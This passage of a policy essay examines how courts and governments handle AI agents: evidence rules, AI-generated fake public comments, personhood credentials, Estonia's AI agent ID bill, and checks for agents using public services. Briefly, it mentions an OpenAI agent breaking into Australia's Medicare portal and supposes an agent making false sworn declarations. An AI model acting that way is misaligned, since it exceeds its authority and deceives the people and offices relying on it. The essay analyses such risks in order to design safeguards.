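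The rule would cover only output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. A bakery log entry showing that the drawing agent uploaded a plan at 11:04 p.m. is an ordinary computer record. The agent's conclusion that the tables left 2 metres of footway is closer to a surveyor's opinion, so the rule might apply.

Rule 707 is not in force. The committee published a first version in August 2025, received mixed comments, and decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* from the lawyers' group LCJ. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"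 the whole project.

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images) but is keeping it in reserve. A party who called a recording fake would first have to produce some evidence, and the other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. The committee saw little urgency because only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced such a dispute (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026)). However, that figure would not include any fakes convincing enough to go unchallenged.

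### Whether an agent can be a witness

A witness in a US federal court must swear or affirm to tell the truth, in a form meant to impress that duty on the witness's conscience. Someone who then lies about an important fact can go to prison for up to five years. An AI agent can't go to prison. It can't take an oath either, as *Rowland* noted of artificial entities.

The threat of punishment can't be essential to giving evidence. English criminal courts hear children under 14 without an oath, and they can't convict a child under ten of a crime. Courts listen to a nine-year-old because questioning can help show whether the child saw the event, remembers it and understands what telling the truth means.

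Questioning works much less well on an agent than on a human witness, because an agent's explanations of its own choices are unreliable. If the width of a footway were in dispute, a lawyer could learn more by having a copy of the agent measure 1,000 similar sites before the trial, which no human witness would agree to do. If the copy got 40 wrong, the court would have useful evidence about the original. The person who ran the test would give that evidence, and can swear to the results and be prosecuted for lying about them, so courts have little need to call the agent itself.

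In October 2022, a robot artist called Ai-Da answered questions from a House of Lords committee about technology and the arts. The committee's chair explained that the robot was not a witness in its own right and that its creator, Aidan Meller, who sat beside it, was responsible for its statements.

Sworn forms may be a bigger problem than live testimony. Suppose an agent enters a false figure on a court form and ticks a box declaring under penalty of perjury that everything is true. A person commits perjury only if they don't believe what they are swearing to. The agent can't commit a crime, and its owner never saw the figure, so the declaration may not expose anyone to punishment. A court can fix this by requiring the owner to confirm the important facts herself after the agent has finished.

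### Fake comments before and after language models

US agencies must usually publish a proposed regulation, accept comments from anyone interested, and respond to the significant points. Commenters do not swear an oath. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million of these, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to them. A 19-year-old student who supported net neutrality submitted another 7.7 million under invented names.

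The student needed only simple software, and much of the text was repetitive enough for analysts to spot. Language models can write comments without that repetition. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, had a model write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments received. When he asked people to tell the model's comments from human ones, they did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency, which removed the model's comments.

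A larger case followed in 2025 in Southern California, where the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for about 17 million people, proposed rules to phase out gas appliances. More than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to records obtained by the Los Angeles Times and reprinted by GovTech. The board rejected the rules in June, seven to five (Canary Media). When staff contacted a sample of the supposed commenters, at least three denied writing or knowing about the messages (CleanTechnica, 2026). State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate in March 2026.

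Three denials of authorship show that some of the 20,000 comments were false, but not how many. An agency that wants to estimate the number should contact commenters at random and publish the replies. If 100 people answered and 30 denied writing their comments, the estimated share of false comments among those from people who answer such messages would be roughly 21% to 39%. The share among all the comments could be higher, because invented people can't reply. No one has shown that the comments changed the result, though one changed vote would have tied it.

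AI also helps real people object. In 2025, a British service called Objector began selling AI-written objections to planning applications for £45. A resident who buys one and agrees with it hasn't deceived anybody, even if the council can't tell her letter from a fake.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguished three kinds of comment in a 2021 recommendation. *Mass* comments come from organised campaigns and are often nearly identical, *computer-generated* comments are written by software, and *falsely attributed* comments carry the name of someone who didn't submit them. The Conference suggested that agencies use software to group duplicates, consider publishing only one copy of an identical letter, and let people ask for the removal of comments falsely submitted in their names. Grouping identical letters helps much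 less now that a language model can word each one differently.

### Forty neighbours who don't exist

Suppose 30 residents comment on the bakery's tables, 20 in favour and 10 against, so a third object. A rival café then has an agent send 40 objections under invented names. The council now counts 50 objections out of 70 comments, or 71%. Eleven fakes would have been enough for a majority. This is the Sybil problem, and a better detector only increases the number of fakes the café has to send. If the council catches 90% of them, the café can send 400 and still get 40 through, at almost no extra cost.

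Limiting each person to one comment works much better. The café's owner could add only her own objection, making 11 objections out of 31 comments, or 35%. To enforce the limit, the council has to recognise when two comments come from the same person. It could ask for names and addresses and check them against the electoral roll. But an agent can copy names from public records, and some tenants won't object to a landlord's plans if the landlord can find out that they did.

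### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a way for someone to prove to a website that she is a real person without revealing who she is. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and different websites can't connect her visits. A consultation could use one like this:

1. A resident visits an issuer, perhaps the passport office, which checks that he is a person and doesn't already have a credential.
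2. His phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs a scrambled version of it without seeing the number.
3. When he comments, the phone proves to the council that it holds a number with a valid signature, without revealing either. Cryptographers call this a *zero-knowledge proof*.
4. The phone also gives the council a pseudonym calculated from the secret and the name of the consultation:

pseudonym = H(secret, consultation)

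H is a hash function, and the proof shows that the phone used the right secret. Someone who comments twice has the same pseudonym both times, so the council counts them once. They have a different pseudonym in another consultation, and nobody can link the two pseudonyms without the secret.

The limit depends on the issuers. If the council accepts credentials from five of them, one person may be able to comment five times. An issuer that secretly created credentials for people who don't exist could run its own Sybil attack.

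The system also takes away some privacy. To prevent duplicates, an issuer has to keep a list of everyone with a credential. Some issuers might rely on iris scans or fingerprints, which people can't replace after a leak. A thief who copied a resident's secret could calculate the resident's pseudonym for every past consultation and find out what the resident had written. Once most people had a credential, websites might start to demand it even where they don't need to count visitors, such as for reading a page or making a casual post. People without documents might also be unable to enrol.

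Even a perfect credential doesn't show who wrote the comment. Adler and colleagues accept that people may let AI act under their credentials. An issuer could require a face scan before each use to make selling credentials harder, but a resident could pass the scan and then let her agent write the comment. The rival café could also pay 40 real people £5 each, or £200 in total, to do the same.

Letting residents comment through AI agents does little harm if the council only wants to count people, because each resident is still counted once. It is more likely to mislead a council that reads the comments to find out what residents think. Hundreds of residents might ask the same popular model to write an objection, and officials could mistake the repeated argument for independent agreement.

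### Judging comments by their content

Many specialists in administrative law would rather ignore who wrote a comment. They argue that a consultation on a US regulation isn't a vote, and that an agency has to answer a good argument whoever makes it. If an AI agent points out that a bakery's plan blocks a fire exit, the council should check the exit, even if the agent belongs to a rival business. This view also protects people who use AI because they write badly or don't speak the language well. The US Federal Communications Commission took a similar position in 2017, saying that it had relied on the substance of the comments, not their number.

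This view is convincing for arguments and for facts that officials can check themselves, but less so for personal experience. "The café's chairs keep me awake until midnight" matters only if the writer exists and lives nearby, so the council has good reason to ask for proof of address. The number of comments may also influence politicians, whatever the law tells them to consider. Members of the California air board had to vote after receiving what the agency's spokesperson called an unusually high number of comments.

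Reading every comment for its content also takes a lot of staff time. At two minutes each, 20,000 differently worded comments would take one official about 18 weeks. AI could sort them by argument so officials read each argument once, but someone would have to check that the software hadn't dropped a point that only one resident made.

A council can therefore accept arguments from anyone, including agents, and ask for identification only from people who describe their own experience. If it also wants to know how many residents object to the tables, it shouldn't count the comments. It could write to randomly chosen local addresses instead. With 200 replies, a result of 33% would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, if the people who replied were typical. The rival café couldn't flood this survey, because the council chooses whom to ask, though some residents would presumably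 let an agent answer the letter.

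## Government services that deal with citizens' agents

A council can't choose who applies for a licence the way it can choose whom to survey, so if residents start using agents for permits, benefits and tax, public offices will have to deal with those agents. They can give agents an officially recognised way to use services, or they can make each service safe whether a person or an agent is using it. Estonia has gone unusually far with the first approach, and a British briefing for senior officials makes a good case for adding the second.

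### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for "AI ID codes". The government's announcement, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), describes agents that act for people, companies or organisations within set limits. An owner might limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a fixed amount. Michal said it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and "who is ultimately responsible". The government didn't specify who that would be, or when it would introduce the codes.

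The plan targets agents that, like the bakery's, log in as their owners and can access everything their owners can, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs*.

By October the plan had become a bill to amend the Public Information Act, which governs state databases. A person could register an extra code for an agent, and authorities could look up the code in a shared register to see whom the agent acts for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government first planned to include companies and allow several agents per person. The government then limited the scheme to individuals, with one agent each, and will assess how that works before going further.

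Starting small limits the damage if something goes wrong. It also avoids the question of which employee may authorise a company's agent. But if the bakery were an Estonian company, it would get nothing from the first version. If its owner traded in her own name, she could register only one agent, though she might want one for permits and another for tax. If both agents used the same code, an official couldn't tell them apart, and cancelling the code would stop both.

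The ministry allowed 12 days for consultation. Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had already criticised the bill by 19 October, according to the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). The IT company Cybernetica, which helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments. It called the bill incomplete and contradictory, warned that it could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. None of them did so by the deadline. The only government body that approved it was the State Chancellery, the office that had announced the plan in June. (A ministry that misses a deadline hasn't necessarily rejected a bill.)

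Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own. This is less ambitious than what Prime Minister Michal had announced. In a post quoted in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), he had called the code "a digital identity for AI agents".

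The minister may have wanted to avoid suggesting that an agent could be a legal person. Slides from a 2026 workshop at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, call legal capacity for agents "at the very least premature" and propose holding existing people and companies accountable. They compare the present situation to a game of hot potato, in which those who bought the tool, built it or trained the model pass the blame to one another. A code linked to a person would at least show officials whom to ask first. But an agent can have a technical identity without legal standing, as secure websites do. Estonia could give each agent its own keys and permissions and still hold the owner responsible for everything it did.

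The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, as Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI*. Supporters called it a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026). The stated aim was now to show whether a person or an agent had acted, and to keep agents' actions safe, controllable and linked to a particular person. A register can create that link, but safety and control depend on what a service requires from an agent before it accepts the code.

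Parliament still has to pass the bill, and news outlets had reported no vote by early December. Estonia is due to hold an election in March 2027, and bills lapse if parliament hasn't passed them by the end of its term.

### Would a register make services less secure?

Cybernetica's development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need a way to authenticate itself and sign that is as strong as an Estonian ID card or its phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. Ansper warned that poorly protected agents with wide powers could make the whole system less safe.

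Estonia's existing identity system supports the first part of his argument. Every resident has a personal identification code, but the code isn't secret and proves nothing by itself. Residents prove their identity with a chip in their card or with a phone, using one PIN to log in and another to sign. If agents had codes but no equivalent of the chip and PINs, anyone could impersonate an agent by typing its code.

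His second point depends on what the agent's credential allows. Suppose that in a given year thieves steal the card and PIN of one in 10,000 residents and the key of one in 100 agents, perhaps because people leave the keys in configuration files. If a service accepts either credential for the same actions, an account with an agent is about a hundred times as likely to have an intruder as one without. If the agent's key only allows it to prepare drafts, a thief can read and corrupt the drafts but can't submit anything. Ansper's warning was about weak security combined with broad authority, and it seems correct for that combination.

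A separate credential for agents should also be compared with what people do now, which is to log in with their card and let an agent take over the browser. Until the session ends, the agent can access nearly everything the resident can, except actions that need a new PIN. A credential limited to one permit could be safer, even if its protection was somewhat weaker than the card's. A bare code wouldn't have this benefit because it wouldn't replace the shared session.

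If services accepted agent codes without verifying them, it would also be hard to tell who was to blame for a false submission. A thief could attach a resident's code to a false application, or the resident could attach it to her own false statement and claim that the software had made it. Holding owners responsible for everything submitted under their codes would remove that excuse, but it would also make them responsible when someone else misused a code. If the agent had to sign each request with a private key, a thief would need the key as well as the code.

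None of this detects an agent that leaves the code out, so the bill's first aim, telling people from agents, relies on owners declaring their agents voluntarily. They are more likely to do so if a declared agent can do something useful that an undeclared one can't, such as continuing to work on a draft after its owner has logged out.

The government has separately approved amendments to the same act that could help owners monitor their agents. Estonia's data tracker lets residents see which state bodies have looked at their personal data. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the tracker covers 22 databases, that agencies join voluntarily, and that it has already helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. The amendments would extend it to about 300 if parliament agrees. If agents had their own credentials, the tracker could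 presumably also show residents what their agents had opened.

### Reason Reserve

A code is useful to a public office only if the office knows how to check it. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) has a project to develop such checks. According to RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the project mainly concerns how a public service verifies an agent's authority and records what the agent does, while the government's AI identity plan concerns how a person gives the agent that authority. The project has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028.

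RIA wants services to separate three activities that a single login usually combines:

- **Reading.** Which information may the agent retrieve, for whom and for what purpose?
- **Acting.** Which applications or changes may it submit?
- **Approving or signing.** When must a person review, confirm or sign?

Permission for one step doesn't imply permission for another. A delegation token could list the bakery agent's permissions to fetch the insurance certificate and submit the application, but the agent might still have to stop for the owner's signature. The signature is the owner's own act, and across the EU the strongest kind of digital signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. If an agent could produce that signature by itself, the signature wouldn't show whether the owner had seen the document.

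The project has four areas of work. RIA will define how an office establishes whom an agent represents and what the agent may do, and what the office needs to know about the organisation responsible for the agent. It will also assess technical standards and test one complete service, including the points where a person has to step in. RIA hasn't publicly named the service, but it uses a permit application as an example.

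Estonia already has much of what it needs to deal with citizens' agents. Its data exchange layer, X-tee, carries requests between organisations' computer systems, and another service, Pääsuke, manages and checks who may represent whom. If an accountant can be listed in Pääsuke as a company's representative, an AI agent might be listed there too, with fewer powers. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) plans to find out where such systems are enough and where they need additions.

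RIA is doing this itself partly to avoid depending on foreign companies' systems. Without a common way to check authority, each AI company might offer its own, and a small office would probably accept only the two or three most popular. RIA also wants owners to be able to withdraw an agent's permissions and prevent any further action under them, which is hard to guarantee when several systems hold copies of those permissions.

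The code could become law more than a year before the project finishes working out how services should use it. The €1 million over two years comes to roughly €42,000 a month, which is enough for a small team and a trial but not for rebuilding many services. If the government waited for the trial, it would lose its claim to be first, but parliament could base the law on a tested method.

### Limits that apply to everyone

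Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, which advises governments, wrote the briefing *Know Your Agent* (2026) for the leaders of public services and established businesses. He starts from the possibility that most agents will never identify themselves as agents. Because an agent in the customer's own browser or phone can look just like the customer, he treats a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a person performed the action.

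When an agent declares itself, the service checks every consequential request in three steps. It first verifies the operator's signature, then confirms that the owner's permission is still valid and covers the exact action requested. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as caps and a fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible. If the request passes, the service acts on it and sends the owner a receipt. Otherwise, it refuses and gives a reason.

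An undeclared agent skips the first two checks, so the third has to do most of the work. In the bakery's case, the council could set it up like this:

| Step | Declared agent | Undeclared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | The software company's signature is valid | The portal sees only the owner's login |
| What did she allow? | One application, four tables, £500, until Friday | No evidence |
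| Cap | One open application for each premises | The same |
| Fresh confirmation | She confirms the tables, hours and width of footway | The same |
| Receipt | Lists the application and names the agent | Lists the application and the account |
| Undo | She can withdraw within a day and get the fee back | The same |

Suppose that at 11 p.m. an undeclared agent applies for fourteen tables. The portal saves the application and asks the owner to confirm "14 tables, Monday to Saturday, until 6 p.m., leaving 2 metres of footway". She reads the message at breakfast, notices the mistake and corrects it. If the council counts the application as submitted only when she confirms it, she also has the whole day to put up the notice, instead of missing the deadline while she slept. And if the licence takes effect by default before any official looks at the plan, at least the owner has looked at the width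 of footway left, the number that matters most for a wheelchair user.

She might still press "yes" without measuring anything. The council would do better to ask her to type the width herself, or to send a photograph with a tape measure in it. (An agent could fake the photograph, though the owner would then have a forgery to explain.)

The confirmation must also reach her by a route the agent can't use. A text message is little help if the agent reads her messages, and an email is worse because the agent has already searched her inbox for the insurance certificate. Estonia has an advantage because residents can confirm with a signing PIN that the agent doesn't know. An English council could use a letter for slow decisions, or a login app that asks for a fingerprint each time, but many councils have no such app.

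These steps take up the time of people who don't use agents. If 1,000 applicants each spend 30 seconds on a confirmation, that takes about eight hours in total, which seems reasonable for a licence that lasts two years. Asking for confirmation before every page would cause consent fatigue, and Loosemore reserves it for unusual or irreversible actions.

The briefing's diagram of the three checks is stricter about signatures, with the rule "No signature, no entry". That rule is reasonable on a channel built only for agents, but on the council's ordinary website it would encourage owners to hide their agents. The council could instead encourage owners to declare their agents by asking for fewer confirmations when the owner's signed permission already covers the exact number of tables.

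An agent's action is easy to undo when it concerns a permit, but much harder to undo in other services. If a hijacked agent changes the bank account that receives a resident's benefits, the office may never recover money paid to the thief. The office could write to her old contact details and hold payments to the new account for three days. But someone who has just fled a violent home may have changed accounts for good reason and need the money that afternoon, so an official would have to be able to release it after speaking to her. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show how signed instructions and restricted means of payment can work together, but doesn't yet know whether the approach will carry over to benefits, health, housing and complaints.

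The limits also cover only what someone does through the service's own forms, so they wouldn't have stopped the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

They would not help much with a flood of genuine requests either. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. If each objection came from a real owner who wanted to object, all of them would pass the checks, and a cap of one objection per property would change nothing. The municipality could hire more staff, or publish the sales behind each valuation so that fewer owners had reason to object. It could also charge a fee, but that would deter poorer owners with good cases as well as owners who object carelessly.

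### Software that tax offices already admit

Tax offices have dealt with taxpayers' software for years. In Britain, a VAT-registered business normally has to file its returns through compatible software under the Making Tax Digital programme. Since April 2026 the programme has also covered income tax for sole traders and landlords whose income from self-employment and property exceeds £50,000.

The tax authority, HMRC, admits software through a process that resembles admitting an AI agent. A software company registers its product with HMRC and tests it on a copy of the system before it gets access to the real one. The taxpayer then signs in on HMRC's own page and authorises the product, so the company never sees her password. The authorisation lasts 18 months unless she withdraws it sooner, but the access tokens the software uses expire after four hours. The software must also send details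 of her device and connection, which help HMRC detect fraud.

HMRC therefore knows which product sent a return and which taxpayer authorised it, and either side can end the arrangement. The bakery owner's council has no such information about her permit. But the permission HMRC relies on covers a kind of tax business and doesn't limit the figures submitted. This is acceptable for accounting software, which mostly adds up what the owner has recorded. An agent that decides whether a new oven counts as a repair needs closer supervision. VAT software must warn the owner that she is making a legal declaration, but the warning does little if an agent reads it.

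Thorpe, of Services Australia, said that Australia lacks the infrastructure for citizens' agents, but businesses there have had some of it for years. A business can install a *machine credential* on its own computer, which lets its accounting software deal with the tax office without somebody logging in each time. With online software, the software company holds the credential, and the business tells the tax office that this company's product may act for it. The software company proves its identity once, and each customer adds a separate link, which it can end without affecting the others.

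An English council could copy either design, but it would be wasteful for some 300 councils to each register the same software companies. A national service could register the companies for all of them, provided the councils agreed on what a pavement licence application has to contain.

### Wallets and national frameworks

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a more general *business wallet*, which a company could use to prove its identity, store and sign official documents, and authorise people to represent it. Public bodies would have to accept it. For an Estonian company that the agent code leaves out, the wallet could provide the missing proof that whoever authorised an agent had the power to do so. The company would still need a rule on whether a program may use that authority without human supervision.

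Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance over registration. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the country's media and technology regulator published in January 2026, advises organisations that deploy agents to limit what the agents can access, name the people accountable for them, and set points at which a person must approve an action. The framework would help a Singaporean company build a permit assistant with these safeguards, but it doesn't require any public office to accept one.

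If an official found the same error in 300 plans, China's planned identifiers for software packages and instances would help trace it to the software responsible. Estonia's code would help an official determine whose application to refuse. NIST's project doesn't yet offer either, because it is limited to agents inside enterprises.

### Albania's AI "minister"

When a government deploys its own agent, it can decide in advance who controls the software and who is accountable for it. Albania's government publicly did the opposite in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant from the state's online services portal, as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional because Albania's ministers must be people eligible to sit in parliament.

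The legal arrangement was more ordinary than the announcement suggested, because the presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Diella can't resign, face prosecution or explain itself to a court, so Rama, as prime minister, answers for it politically. A company that lost a tender would still have to challenge the public body that awarded the contract.

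The larger difficulty is that people decide what the software does. Albania's National Agency for Information Society built Diella with help from Microsoft. In December 2025 prosecutors put the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations are unproven and concern the agency's own contracts, not Diella's decisions. A program that scores bids can't take a bribe, but someone who controls its instructions could favour a bidder with a small change to the scoring. An outsider could detect that only if the agency published the criteria and kept a record of every change, with the name of the official who approved it.
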